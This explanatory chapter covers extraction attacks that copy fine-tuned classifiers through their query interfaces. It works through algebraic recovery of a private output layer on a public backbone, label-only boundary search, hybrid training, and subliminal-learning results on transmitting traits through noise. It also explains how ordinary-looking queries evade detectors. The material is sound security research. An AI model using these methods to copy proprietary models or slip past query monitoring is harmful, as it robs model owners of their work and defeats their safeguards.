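# Shared Public Pretrained Models and the Cheap Copying of Fine-Tuned Models

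## What is public and what is private in a fine-tuned model

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model through its query interface. An attacker who cannot see inside the model sends it inputs, records the answers and uses them to build a second model that behaves like the first. This section considers models whose owners downloaded a public pretrained model and adapted it to a task with private data. The attacker can start from the same public model. Since 2019, researchers have found that copying under these conditions is cheap, sometimes even when the queries are strings of random words. It is less clear why. The attacker may benefit from having the same starting weights as the owner, or simply from having any good pretrained model. An owner who wants protection needs to know which, because hiding or changing the starting model would help in the first case but do little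 in the second.

### From public backbone to private service

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining sets the weights using a large body of general material that nobody has to label by hand. The standard example in this literature is BERT, a text model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, selected 15 per cent of the word pieces in each text, masked most of them, and trained the network to recover the selected pieces from the words on both sides. They also trained it to classify whether the second sentence in a pair really followed the first. The training text came from English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words).

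Pretraining produces a backbone, the large part of a model that turns an input into a vector of features called an embedding. BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two main versions, has about 110 million weights and produces embeddings with 768 entries.

An embedding does not tell a customer whether a review is favourable. The developer therefore adds a head, a small task-specific layer that turns the backbone's features into an answer, and trains on labelled examples of the task. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it takes little computation compared with pretraining. Devlin and colleagues say that any result in their paper can be reproduced in an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, a rented Google processor. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes BERT-like models as a pretrained network plus a small classification layer.

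Developers adapt a backbone in three common ways, and each leaves a different set of numbers secret.

Linear probing is the fine-tuning method that takes the least computation. The developer freezes the backbone and trains only the head, so only the head's weights are private. Anyone who downloads the public model can compute the embedding of any input exactly as the service does. Training only the head can also give better accuracy on data unlike the training data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared linear probing with retraining the whole network on ten datasets. On average, retraining the whole network gave 2 per cent higher accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, and 7 per cent lower accuracy on test data from a different source.

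*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a middle course called low-rank adaptation. For a backbone weight matrix W₀ with 768 rows and 768 columns, LoRA leaves W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, U (768 by r) and V (r by 768), where the rank r is small. The adapted model then computes with W₀ + UV. At r = 8, the developer trains 12,288 numbers instead of the matrix's full 589,824. On RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT with 125 million weights, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million numbers and averaged 87.2 on a standard set of language tasks, against a published 86.4 for training all the weights. The private part is now the head plus U and V for every adapted matrix. This is still a small fraction of the model, but U and V change the backbone, so an outsider who runs the public version gets embeddings that only approximate the victim's.

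In full fine-tuning, the developer trains every weight. The final weights are Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the public starting point and ΔΦ is the sum of all the training steps. ΔΦ has as many entries as the model has weights, and all of them are secret, but an outsider still knows roughly where the final weights lie because the starting point is public and the steps are small. For their main language tasks, Devlin and colleagues used learning rates (the factor that sets the size of each step) between 0.00002 and 0.00005 and went through the data three times. How far the victim's embeddings drift from the public ones during training is important and has to be measured.

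One formula covers all three cases. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, write the model under attack as a head applied to a backbone, which in essence is

h(x) = softmax(A·g(x) + b)

Here x is the input and g(x) is its embedding. The matrix A has one row of weights for each class, and the vector b has one number for each class. The sum A·g(x) + b gives the logits z, which are the raw class scores. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, with class i receiving exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The function g is identical to the public backbone under linear probing but only resembles it under LoRA or full fine-tuning.

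A head that sorts text into two classes on top of BERT-base has 2 × 768 weights and two biases, or 1,538 parameters, while the public backbone has about 110 million. If a company trains only the head, which is called linear probing, about one in 70,000 of the model's parameters is private.

### What the attacker can do

The model behind the query interface is the victim, and the model that the attacker builds is the copy. The attacker may submit any input and read the answer, and sees neither the victim's weights nor its embeddings nor the owner's training data. Queries cost money and can attract notice, so there is a query budget, a cap on the number of inputs the attacker may send. (Readers who go on to the papers will meet other names. In the survey by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, the victim is the "target model" and the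 copy the "substitute model".)

How much an attacker learns from each query depends on the form of the answer. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks the forms from least to most informative: the top label alone, the label with its confidence, scores for some or all classes, and raw logits. Most experiments use either hard or soft labels. A hard label names only the top class, such as "positive", while a soft label gives a probability for every class, such as 0.93 for positive and 0.07 for negative. With two classes, a hard label carries at most one bit, and a soft label also shows the model's confidence. *MeaeQ* (2023) treats hard labels as the most challenging setting for the attacker and full probability vectors as less practical to expect from a public interface, so results that rely on soft labels may not carry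 over to such interfaces.

The usual attack is plain supervised training. The attacker collects or invents inputs, sends them to the victim, and stores each input with its answer. The attacker then downloads a backbone, adds a new head, and fine-tunes both on the stored pairs, treating the victim's answers as correct labels. Engineers do something similar in distillation, where they train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Krishna and Papernot (2020), in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*, point out that the distiller normally has the original training data (or data like it) and the full scores, and wants a smaller model, whereas the attacker often has neither the data nor the scores and doesn't need a smaller model.

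In an identical-backbone attack, the attacker starts from the same pretrained weights as the victim, while in a cross-backbone attack, the attacker starts from other pretrained weights. "Identical" refers only to the starting point, since the owner may have changed the victim's backbone substantially during training. Jagielski and colleagues include a public ancestor of the victim among the things an attacker may know. Some owners may name the ancestor in their documentation, and others may not disclose it.

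### Two ways to judge a copy

Accuracy is how often a model gives the correct answer on the task's test set. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is how often the copy gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. An attacker who wants to stop paying for the service, or to sell a rival one, cares about accuracy. Agreement matters to an attacker who wants to rehearse an attack offline, for instance by searching for inputs that the victim gets wrong, because the copy has to make the same mistakes.

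Accuracy and agreement can differ even on the same test. Suppose the victim and the copy each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If they fail on different questions, they disagree on 20, so their agreement is only 80 per cent.

*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) describes copying a model that answers questions about a paragraph. On the standard development questions, the copy scored 86.1 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, against 90.6 for the victim. The copy's agreement with the victim was 86.6 on those questions but only 59.2 on held-out artificial questions made by the same method as the copy's training queries. An agreement figure therefore applies only to the set of inputs it was measured on, and a copy may match the victim closely on the questions customers ask but differ from it on others.

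Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues copied fine-tuned models whose owners had frozen the pretrained backbone. The copies gave the same predictions as the originals 100 per cent of the time, including when the originals were wrong. These originals were also the least accurate in the study, since accuracy rose as the owner's training changed the backbone more.

Jagielski and colleagues give a rough benchmark for high agreement, based on small classifiers of clothing images. They retrained the same kind of network on the same data, with the same initial weights and the same order of examples, and it still agreed with the original on only 93.7 per cent of test images, because graphics hardware introduces small variations. Agreement was 93.4 per cent with nothing shared except the data and 93.1 per cent with only the initial weights shared, so sharing those weights alone did not raise agreement. But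 the initial weights were random numbers, whereas pretrained weights already encode a great deal about images or language. The result is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle whether sharing a public backbone raises agreement.

### How the question arose

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that models behind paid prediction services could be copied. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two companies that sold machine learning over the web, and copied them with between 650 and 4,013 queries. The copies matched the originals on every input tested. These models were simple. A logistic regression on d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, and each soft answer supplies one linear equation, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all. A small neural network with 2,225 unknowns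 took up to 11,125 queries to copy near-perfectly. At a similar rate, a secret network of BERT's size would take more than a hundred million queries, and Jagielski and colleagues later proved that for some networks the number of queries needed for an exact copy grows exponentially with the network's width. Krishna and colleagues argued that transfer learning, the practice of starting from a pretrained model, had created another way to copy models. Pretraining lets the owner use a thin task layer and fewer labelled examples, and they suspected that it helped the attacker in the same way. Their most expensive attack on a BERT-based victim cost about $500.

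Three explanations could account for such a price, and more than one may be true. They differ in whether they require the attacker to use the same backbone as the victim.

- The private part is small once the features are known: an attacker who can compute the victim's embeddings, exactly or nearly so, has only the head left to find.
- Shared starting weights make any answer informative: if victim and copy begin from the same point, even the answer to a meaningless input may carry information about how fine-tuning moved the victim away from it (a hypothesis, at this stage).
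- Any strong pretrained model needs few labels, shared or not: its features already suit many tasks, so a modest number of the victim's answers is enough to train it, whatever backbone the victim has.

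## Recovering a private output layer on a frozen public backbone

If the owner trained only the head, an attacker with the same public backbone needs to recover only the head. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues showed that the attacker can do this by solving linear equations, without training anything. This is the clearest case in which the attacker gains from having the victim's backbone weights, because the equations hold exactly only for the embeddings that the victim's model uses. The advantage shrinks if the owner also trains the backbone.

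### The attack as a system of equations

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker collects N different inputs, where N is larger than n, the number of entries in an embedding.
2. The attacker runs each input through the downloaded backbone and stores its embedding g(x).
3. The attacker sends the same inputs to the victim and stores the answers.
4. The attacker solves for the weights A and biases b that turn the stored embeddings into the stored answers.

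The copy is the public backbone with the recovered head on top.

Suppose first that the victim returns logits. The logit of class i is aᵢ·g(x) + bᵢ, where aᵢ is the row of A for that class. Each query gives one linear equation in aᵢ and bᵢ, as with the logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues copied, so n + 1 queries are enough, or 769 for BERT-base. More classes don't raise this number, because every response includes a logit for each class.

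The count assumes that the equations are independent, meaning none follows from the others. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues proved that n or fewer embeddings drawn uniformly at random from a cube are independent with probability 1. This is because the earlier vectors span a lower-dimensional subspace, and a new random vector has zero probability of lying in it. Real embeddings don't fill a cube uniformly, so the proof covers an idealised case.

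Earlier algebraic attacks needed more control over the victim model. The attacker raised one input of a layer by one unit, and the resulting change in the logits gave one column of the weights. To do this with BERT's head, an attacker would have to write a sentence with a prescribed embedding, which amounts to inverting the backbone. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues avoided this problem because their attacker only has to know the embeddings, and can use any sentences whose embeddings are linearly independent.

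Most services return probabilities rather than logits. The logarithm of the probability of class i is

ln pᵢ = zᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The last term mixes all the logits together, but it is the same for every class. If the attacker subtracts the log-probability of class 1 from that of class i, the term cancels:

ln pᵢ − ln p₁ = (aᵢ − a₁)·g(x) + (bᵢ − b₁)

This is again a linear equation, in the differences between two rows of the head. The attacker can learn only these differences from the probabilities, because adding the same vector to every row of A would shift all the logits for a given input by the same amount and leave the softmax output unchanged. The attacker can therefore set the first row and its bias to zero and solve for the rest. For a two-class head on BERT-base, this leaves 769 of the 1,538 parameters to find.

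The missing shift doesn't matter to someone who wants a working copy. However, Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that floating-point rounding can reveal the shift when a language-model service lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen words.

### A worked example

Take a service with two classes and a backbone whose embeddings have only two entries. The attacker picks three inputs with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the service returns probabilities of 0.924, 0.378 and 0.818 for "positive". With two classes, the difference of log-probabilities is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The three values are 2.5, −0.5 and 1.5 after rounding, which gives

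w₁ + b = 2.5

w₂ + b = −0.5

w₁ + w₂ + b = 1.5

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives b = 0.5, so w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The attacker can now compute the service's outputs without querying it. For example, an input with embedding (2, 1) has log-odds of 2 × 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, or a probability of 0.971.

The owner's actual head might have the row (3, 1) with bias 0 for "positive" and the row (1, 2) with bias −0.5 for "negative". The attacker can't tell this head from one with rows (2, −1) and (0, 0) and biases 0.5 and 0, because both give the same probabilities for every input.

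### Why attackers send more than the minimum

Three equations were enough here because the three embeddings were not close to lying on one line. If the third embedding had been (0.5, 0.51), almost on the line between the other two, and the service had rounded its probabilities to two decimals, the attacker would have received 0.92, 0.38 and 0.73. The computed bias would then be −2.3 and the weights about (4.8, 1.8), with the wrong sign on the second weight. With the original third embedding and the same rounding, the computed bias is 0.44, close to the true 0.5.

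*Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) bounds this effect. If each log-odds value is off by at most η and there are p features, the error in a recovered row of weights is at most η × √p × ‖Φ⁻¹‖, where Φ is the matrix of query embeddings. The norm ‖Φ⁻¹‖ grows without limit as the embeddings approach linear dependence. Probabilities near zero cause a further problem, because if a service rounds 0.003 down to 0.00, the attacker has to take the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

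The attacker can address this by sending more queries than there are unknowns. No single head will then fit every equation exactly, so the attacker uses least squares, which picks the head with the smallest sum of squared errors. Errors partly average out, and a few nearly dependent embeddings do less harm. The extra equations also let the attacker check the backbone, because large errors after the fit suggest that the victim's backbone isn't the one the attacker downloaded.

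Yao tested the recovery on images. The victim model used frozen features from CLIP, a public model that embeds images and text, and a softmax head that classified images as real photographs or the output of two image generators. After 2,048 queries that returned full probabilities, the recovered scores differed from the victim's by about 0.00000007. The victim ran locally behind a simulated interface and classified only 52 per cent of test images correctly.

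Embeddings may also not use all their dimensions. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) discusses GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with a nominal width of 768, for which an extraction attack found a width of 757. If embeddings never vary in some direction, no query can reveal the head's weights along it, but those weights also never affect an answer.

A public backbone removes an ambiguity that remains when the backbone is secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovers the final layer of a language model from its logits alone, without knowing the embeddings. It proves that this method yields W·G, where W is the true layer and G is an unknown square matrix with as many rows as the embedding has entries. At a width of 768, G has 589,824 entries. An attacker who can compute the embeddings from a public backbone does not face this ambiguity,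 and also has the backbone needed to use the recovered layer.

### Tests on BERT

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues ran the attack on BERT-base and on BERT-small, a version with 4 layers instead of 12 and embeddings of 512 entries. The victim models performed one of two tasks: SST-2, which is classifying a sentence as positive or negative, and MNLI, which is identifying which of three relations holds between two sentences, for example whether the second follows from the first. Every victim trained for three passes through its data, with a learning rate of 0.00002 for the head and between zero (frozen) and 0.00002 for the backbone. The table shows the two extremes of the backbone's learning rate.

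| Task and backbone | Frozen: queries | Frozen: victim's accuracy | Frozen: agreement | Fine-tuned: queries | Fine-tuned: victim's accuracy | Fine-tuned: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | 769 | 75% | 100% | 1,821 | 91% | 83% |
| SST-2, BERT-small | 513 | 70% | 100% | 1,821 | 87% | 79% |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 1,536 | 43% | 100% | 3,456 | 83% | 44% |
| MNLI, BERT-small | 1,024 | 45% | 100% | 3,584 | 77% | 44% |

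(The paper prints the two query counts for frozen MNLI victims the other way round. It also describes both as twice the embedding size, which is 1,536 for BERT-base and 1,024 for BERT-small.)

On SST-2, the theoretical minimum of n + 1 queries was enough for perfect agreement, so the idealised assumption about embeddings caused no problem in practice. MNLI needed about twice the minimum.

The frozen victims were poor models, with only 43 per cent accuracy on MNLI, where guessing gives 33. But they may have been weaker than necessary. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues attacked fine-tuned victims by algebra alone, some copies reached 79 per cent accuracy. Each copy was only a linear head on the unchanged public backbone, the same design as the frozen victims, the best of which had reached 75 per cent. An owner who trained a head more thoroughly would have a better service, and an attacker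 would need no more equations to copy it.

Some services run the public backbone on the user's side. In the extraction test of one such system, *Gecko* (2026), attackers gained no consistent advantage from reusing the public parts, but they trained their copies instead of solving equations.

### Ordinary queries and random ones

The attacker can use the same kind of input as a paying customer. For most of these tests Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues queried the victims with the tasks' own test sentences, which the victims had not seen in training. They also tried meaningless strings. Against BERT-base victims with fully fine-tuned backbones, and with 1,536 queries in each case, the results on SST-2 were as follows:

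- Copies built from real sentences agreed with the victim on 81 per cent of real sentences and 89 per cent of random strings.
- Copies built from random strings agreed with it on 63 per cent of real sentences and 90 per cent of random strings.

On MNLI, copies built from random strings agreed with the BERT-base victim on 74 per cent of random inputs but only 36 per cent of real ones. This gives the attacker a good reason to send real sentences, besides avoiding notice.

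Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues argue that defences that look for unusual query patterns would miss this attack, because a service can't distinguish 1,536 ordinary sentences from legitimate use. They didn't test the attack against a working detector, but their argument is strong when the victim's backbone is frozen. In that case the attacker only needs inputs whose embeddings are independent, and normal traffic has that property.

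### What fine-tuning the backbone changes

With 1,536 queries, agreement fell from 100 per cent as the backbone's learning rate increased. The copy's accuracy first rose slightly, probably because a little fine-tuning improves the victim's answers while keeping its embeddings similar to the public ones, and then fell too.

Agreement falls once the owner's training has changed the backbone, because the attacker then pairs the victim's answers with embeddings that the victim no longer computes. Least squares still returns a head, but it is only the linear function of the public features that best fits the victim's answers. More queries can't correct the mismatch. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues saw agreement rise sharply at first, with diminishing returns once the number of queries passed about twice the embedding size.

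This probably also explains why the two tasks had such different results. A linear head on public BERT features can already do fairly well on SST-2, as the 79 per cent copies show. On MNLI, even heads the owner trained on correct labels reached only 43 to 45 per cent on frozen features. The useful information about sentence pairs seems to appear in the embeddings during fine-tuning, where the attacker can't see it. The algebraic copies of fine-tuned MNLI victims agreed with them 44 per cent of the time.

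Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compared their algebraic attack on SST-2 with the learning-based attack of Krishna and colleagues. Theirs used 1,821 queries instead of 67,349, and its agreement with the victim was about 10 points lower. But this comparison overstates the benefit of the algebra. In a separate experiment in the same paper, the attacker fine-tuned a public BERT-base on a victim's answers to 1,536 sentences from Wikipedia. That copy reached 91.6 per cent agreement on SST-2, while the algebraic attack reached 81 per cent with the same number of task sentences. The two experiments didn't use identical victims, but the gap is large. Against a fine-tuned SST-2 victim, most of the reduction in queries seems to come from the pretrained starting point and little from solving equations. The attacker started from the victim's own public backbone in both experiments, so we can't tell from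 them whether another good backbone would have worked as well.

Khilar gives a reason to doubt that the attacker could extend the algebra to layers the owner has changed. In a toy network with one hidden layer beneath the output layer, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one hidden matrix could change without altering any output, because no input ever exercised them. No set of answers can determine such weights. An attacker can still train a backbone that behaves similarly, as the combined attack of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues does.

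### Combining training with algebra

The hybrid attack begins with the usual training on the victim's soft labels. The attacker then discards the newly trained head but keeps the backbone, whose embeddings should now be closer to the victim's than the public backbone's are. Next, without querying the victim again, the attacker runs the same inputs through this backbone, sets up the equations with the soft labels already collected, and solves for a replacement head.

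The trained head and the computed one are fitted to the same answers, but with different objectives. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues attribute the benefit of replacing the first with the second to this difference. Training minimises cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifiers, plus a penalty that keeps weights small. Least squares has no such penalty and matches the victim's log-probabilities directly.

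They tested six pretrained models on SST-2, MNLI and a news-classification task, for 18 combinations, with queries made from Wikipedia sentences. The larger query budget was a tenth of the victim's training set size, or between 6,734 and 39,270 queries. At that budget, the hybrid copy was more accurate than the purely trained one in 16 combinations, equally accurate in one and less accurate in one. Agreement rose in 14, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The largest gains were on MNLI with DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, where accuracy rose from 61.3 to 64.3 per cent and agreement from 65.4 to 69.4 per cent.

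Most gains were far smaller, with a median accuracy improvement of 0.3 points. The results table gives one figure per combination and no spread across repeated runs, so many of these differences could be due to chance, although their direction is fairly consistent.

With only 1,536 queries, twice the embedding size, the hybrid attack lowered accuracy in 10 of the 18 combinations. The largest drop was for RoBERTa on the news task, from 90.1 to 81.1 per cent. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues suspect that so few queries leave the trained backbone too far from the victim's for the equations to help. Another cause may be that, for each pair of classes, the queries give only 1,536 equations in 769 unknowns. This leaves little surplus to average out the errors, so least squares absorbs them into the weights.

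### When the service returns only a label

All these attacks use probabilities. With m classes, a hard label carries at most log₂ m bits, or about 1.6 for the three classes of MNLI. Yao uses the same counting in a more general proof. If each answer is one of M symbols, q queries can produce at most M^q different records, and an attacker can't tell apart more possibilities than there are records. To fix 769 numbers to ten binary digits each, an attacker would need 7,690 bits, and so at least 7,690 yes-or-no answers. A probability printed to three decimals can carry almost 10 bits by itself. (A copy may agree with the victim on most inputs without such precise weights.)

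Hard labels also don't reveal the scale of the head. In the worked example, weights of (2, −1) with bias 0.5 and weights of (4, −2) with bias 1 produce the same label for every input, but for the embedding (1, 0) the first head gives a probability of 0.924 and the second 0.993. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore match the victim's decisions but has to guess its probabilities.

An attacker can still obtain equations from labels alone, but each one takes about ten queries instead of one. The embedding (1, 0) gets the label "positive" and (0, 1) gets "negative", so the label changes somewhere on the line between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Ten such steps locate the change to within a thousandth of the line's length. It lies at (1/6, 5/6), where the log-odds are zero, so w₁/6 + 5w₂/6 + b = 0. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic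 Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) applies the same principle to networks with hidden layers, finding points on the decision boundary and then solving linear systems.

In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) connected this problem to active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. The simplest model they attack is a half-space, a classifier that answers according to the sign of w·x, where w is a vector of length 1 with d entries. The attacker wants a vector within distance ε of w. A known algorithm can find one with O(d log(1/ε)) queries, and in experiments it took about 2d log(1/ε). For an attacker who learns from random examples, the classic bound is of order (d/ε) log(1/ε), plus a term for the desired confidence. When d = 1, for example, the task is to find a threshold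 on a line, and locating it to within a thousandth takes ten queries by repeated halving, compared with on the order of a thousand randomly sampled points.

On a set of handwritten digits with 64 features, the attack of Chandrasekaran and colleagues reached an error of 0.0001 with 900 queries, which cost $0.09 at Amazon's price at the time. That number of queries is close to the information limit, since specifying a direction in 64 dimensions at that precision takes roughly 840 bits. At the same rate per feature, a two-class head on BERT-base would need about 10,800 label-only queries, costing about a dollar. This is about 14 times the number of queries that suffices when the model returns probabilities.

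The bound rests on several assumptions, some of which are hard to meet for a text service built on BERT. There must be two classes, and the labels must have no random errors. The half-space must pass through the origin, which an attacker can arrange by treating the bias as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. The victim must be exactly linear in the features that the attacker computes, which holds for public embeddings only if the owner froze the backbone. Finally, the attacker must be able to query any point. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that a query in a feature space is valid only if some real input produces those features. For example, an attacker can't submit a text that lies halfway between two sentences.

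A text attacker can work around the restriction by choosing among existing sentences. The attacker can embed a million of them with the public backbone without making any queries, then submit only those nearest to the current estimate of the boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use this kind of selection against other classifiers. They also cite results showing that a learner of half-spaces who selects from natural examples needs about d log(1/ε) labels, up to smaller factors, if the examples follow a log-concave distribution (one of a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the bell curve). Whether BERT's embeddings are close enough to such a distribution would have to be tested.

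In older experiments, withholding probabilities made copying harder but did not prevent it. Using labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues matched several kinds of simple model on more than 99 per cent of the input space, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as with confidence values. The copies lost more accuracy in Yao's larger test, which used image detectors with five classes. With full probability vectors, the copies' scores were within about 0.005 of the victims' on 95 per cent of validation images. With only top labels, that margin grew to 1.0, the largest possible. Yao could still use these inaccurate copies to design small changes to images, and 75 per cent of the altered images made the linear victim give the label the attacker wanted.

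## Why copying is easier when both models start from the same weights

If the owner fine-tuned the whole backbone, the attacker can no longer compute the victim's features exactly, but can still train a copy on the victim's answers. Mathematically, this should work better if the copy starts from the same weights as the victim did, because each small training step then moves the copy towards the victim, or at least not away from it, even if the query is noise.

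### A single training step

Let θ₀ be the public weights, a list of P numbers, and let D be the total change the owner's training made to them. The victim's weights are θ₀ + D, and the copy starts from θ₀. Let f(x; θ) be the k logits that a model with weights θ computes for an input x. For now, assume θ₀ includes the head, so both models also started with the same head.

The Jacobian J(x) records how the logits respond to small changes in the weights. It has k rows and P columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which logit i changes as weight j increases, measured at θ₀. If D is small, then

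f(x; θ₀ + D) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)D

The product J(x)D is a list of k numbers: the victim's logits for x minus the public model's.

The attacker sends x to the victim and trains the copy to reduce half the squared difference between the two sets of logits. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces this error fastest. With learning rate η, the first step is

Δ ≈ η J(x)ᵀJ(x)D

Here J(x)ᵀ is the Jacobian with its rows and columns swapped. It turns an error in the k logits into a correction for each of the P weights. To check whether Δ leads towards the victim, take its inner product with D, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The inner product is positive if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. In this case it is

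D·Δ ≈ η DᵀJ(x)ᵀJ(x)D = η |J(x)D|²

This is η times a squared length, so it is never negative. It is zero only if J(x)D is zero. In that case, to a first approximation, fine-tuning did not change the answer to x, and the copy does not move.

The derivation doesn't require a correct answer to x or assume anything about what x means, so x can be noise. An image of random pixels passes through the same weights as a photograph, so if fine-tuning changed those weights, it probably changed the output for the noise too. The query's usefulness for copying is proportional to the square of that change in output.

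A training step moves the copy closer to the victim only if the step size η is small enough. The step changes the squared distance between their weights by −2η|J(x)D|² + η²|J(x)ᵀJ(x)D|². If η is too large, the second term outweighs the first and the copy overshoots.

The guarantee also depends on what the service returns. If it returns probabilities and the attacker trains with cross-entropy, the inner product is still never negative. This is no longer guaranteed if the service returns only hard labels. Suppose the public model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for some input, the victim gives it 0.7, and the service returns only the word "positive". Training then pushes the copy from 0.9 towards 1, away from the victim's 0.7.

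### A digit classifier trained on noise

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem of this kind in *Subliminal Learning*, where they call the victim the "teacher" and the copy the "student". As Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Learning Through Noise*, if both models start from the same weights, one gradient step by the student on any output of the teacher has a non-negative inner product with the teacher's own update. The student can then pick up a trait of the teacher from data that seem unrelated to that trait, which Cloud, Le and colleagues call subliminal learning.

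Their simplest demonstration uses a small network that classifies handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random initial weights as the teacher and trains on images of pure noise to match only the teacher's three auxiliary outputs. Its training data includes no digits, labels or digit outputs from the teacher. The experimenters then test the student on real digits.

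In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment with 100 random seeds. The students averaged 55 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives about 10, but single runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a network with one hidden layer. Their student reached 75.16 per cent accuracy when it started from the same weights as its teacher, and 9.52 per cent when it started from different weights.

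That drop overstates how much the student needs the teacher's starting weights, because of how the experiment is designed. Training never changes the weights of the student's ten digit outputs, so the student has to read digits with its initial output weights. If those differ from the teacher's, the student fails however closely its hidden layers resemble the teacher's. Brockers and colleagues redrew the student's weights one layer at a time to separate the layers' effects. Accuracy stayed at chance in every test with new digit outputs. When they kept the original output weights and redrew the hidden layers, accuracy fell but recovered once the student had enough auxiliary outputs to match. Students with one layer more or fewer also learned, as did a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters.

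An attacker who copies a classifier directly trains the outputs that the copy will use. This avoids the most damaging mismatch in the digit experiment, so an attacker with a different backbone should do much better than you would expect from the 9.52 per cent result.

Li and colleagues also found that their student models learned more from noise than from real digits. Their explanation is that random pixels excite many directions in the network, while digits resemble one another and excite fewer. The advantage of noise may not carry over to text classifiers. In the algebraic attack of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues on fine-tuned BERT models, random strings produced worse copies than real sentences did, at least when the copies were tested on real sentences.

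### Many steps and larger changes

The theorem covers one step from the shared starting point. After that step, the copy has different weights and a different Jacobian, and the victim may be too far away for the linear approximation to hold. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore describes the theorem as local. A victim that has moved further from the start gives a clearer signal at first, because its answers differ more from the public model's. But the copy can then learn to match those answers while its weights move in directions largely unrelated to what the victim learned.

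At each step of a full training run, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would reduce the student's error on noise with the direction that would reduce its error on digits. The two had a positive inner product on 78 per cent of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. When they removed the shared component from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student matched the teacher's auxiliary outputs as well as before. Because the overlap was so weak, the students needed many small steps for its effect to add up.

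Copying can fail even when the two models share every starting weight. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, the teacher still learned the digits but the student's accuracy collapsed. They trace most of the collapse to the student's auxiliary output weights, which drifted away from the teacher's during training.

### Directions that no query reaches

Even if all changes are small, the copy moves towards the victim only in directions that affect the answers to the queries. A model with three weights shows this. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, with public weights (1, 1, 1) and D = (2, −1, 3), so the victim has weights (3, 0, 4). In a linear model the Jacobian is just the input, and each step is

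Δ = η (x·D) x

Suppose the attacker only sends inputs whose third entry is zero. Then the third entry of every step is also zero. With enough queries, the copy reaches (3, 0, 1) and stops changing. It now gives the same output as the victim on every input whose third entry is zero, and no step had a negative inner product with D. But on the input (0, 0, 1), the copy outputs 1 and the victim outputs 4.

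If the attacker instead starts from (−2, 5, 7), the same queries bring the copy to (3, 0, 7), which is just as good on the queried inputs. In this model, the shared start matters only for the third weight, which the queries don't test, and only if the owner's training left that weight unchanged. With D = (2, −1, 0), the copy that started from the public weights ends up identical to the victim, while the other copy has a third weight of 7 instead of 1.

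This suggests that, in real models, starting from the victim's backbone is most likely to help on inputs unlike the attacker's queries, when the query budget is small, and when fine-tuning changed little. An attacker who can send many on-topic queries needs the backbone less.

The number of outputs also limits each step, because J(x)ᵀJ(x)D is a combination of the k rows of J(x). In *zroe1's Shortform*, forum user zroe1 found about as many new directions in the last hidden layer of a digit student as there were auxiliary outputs to match, but calls these ideas incomplete and speculative. The limit applies only to a single query, because a deep network has a different Jacobian for each input. When Brockers and colleagues gave students a single auxiliary output to match and a very large number of noise images, accuracy peaked at about 83 per cent.

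### Different random heads

The derivation assumed that both models began with the same head, which is usually false for a classifier built on a public backbone. The owner and the attacker each add their own head with random weights, and neither head is in the public download.

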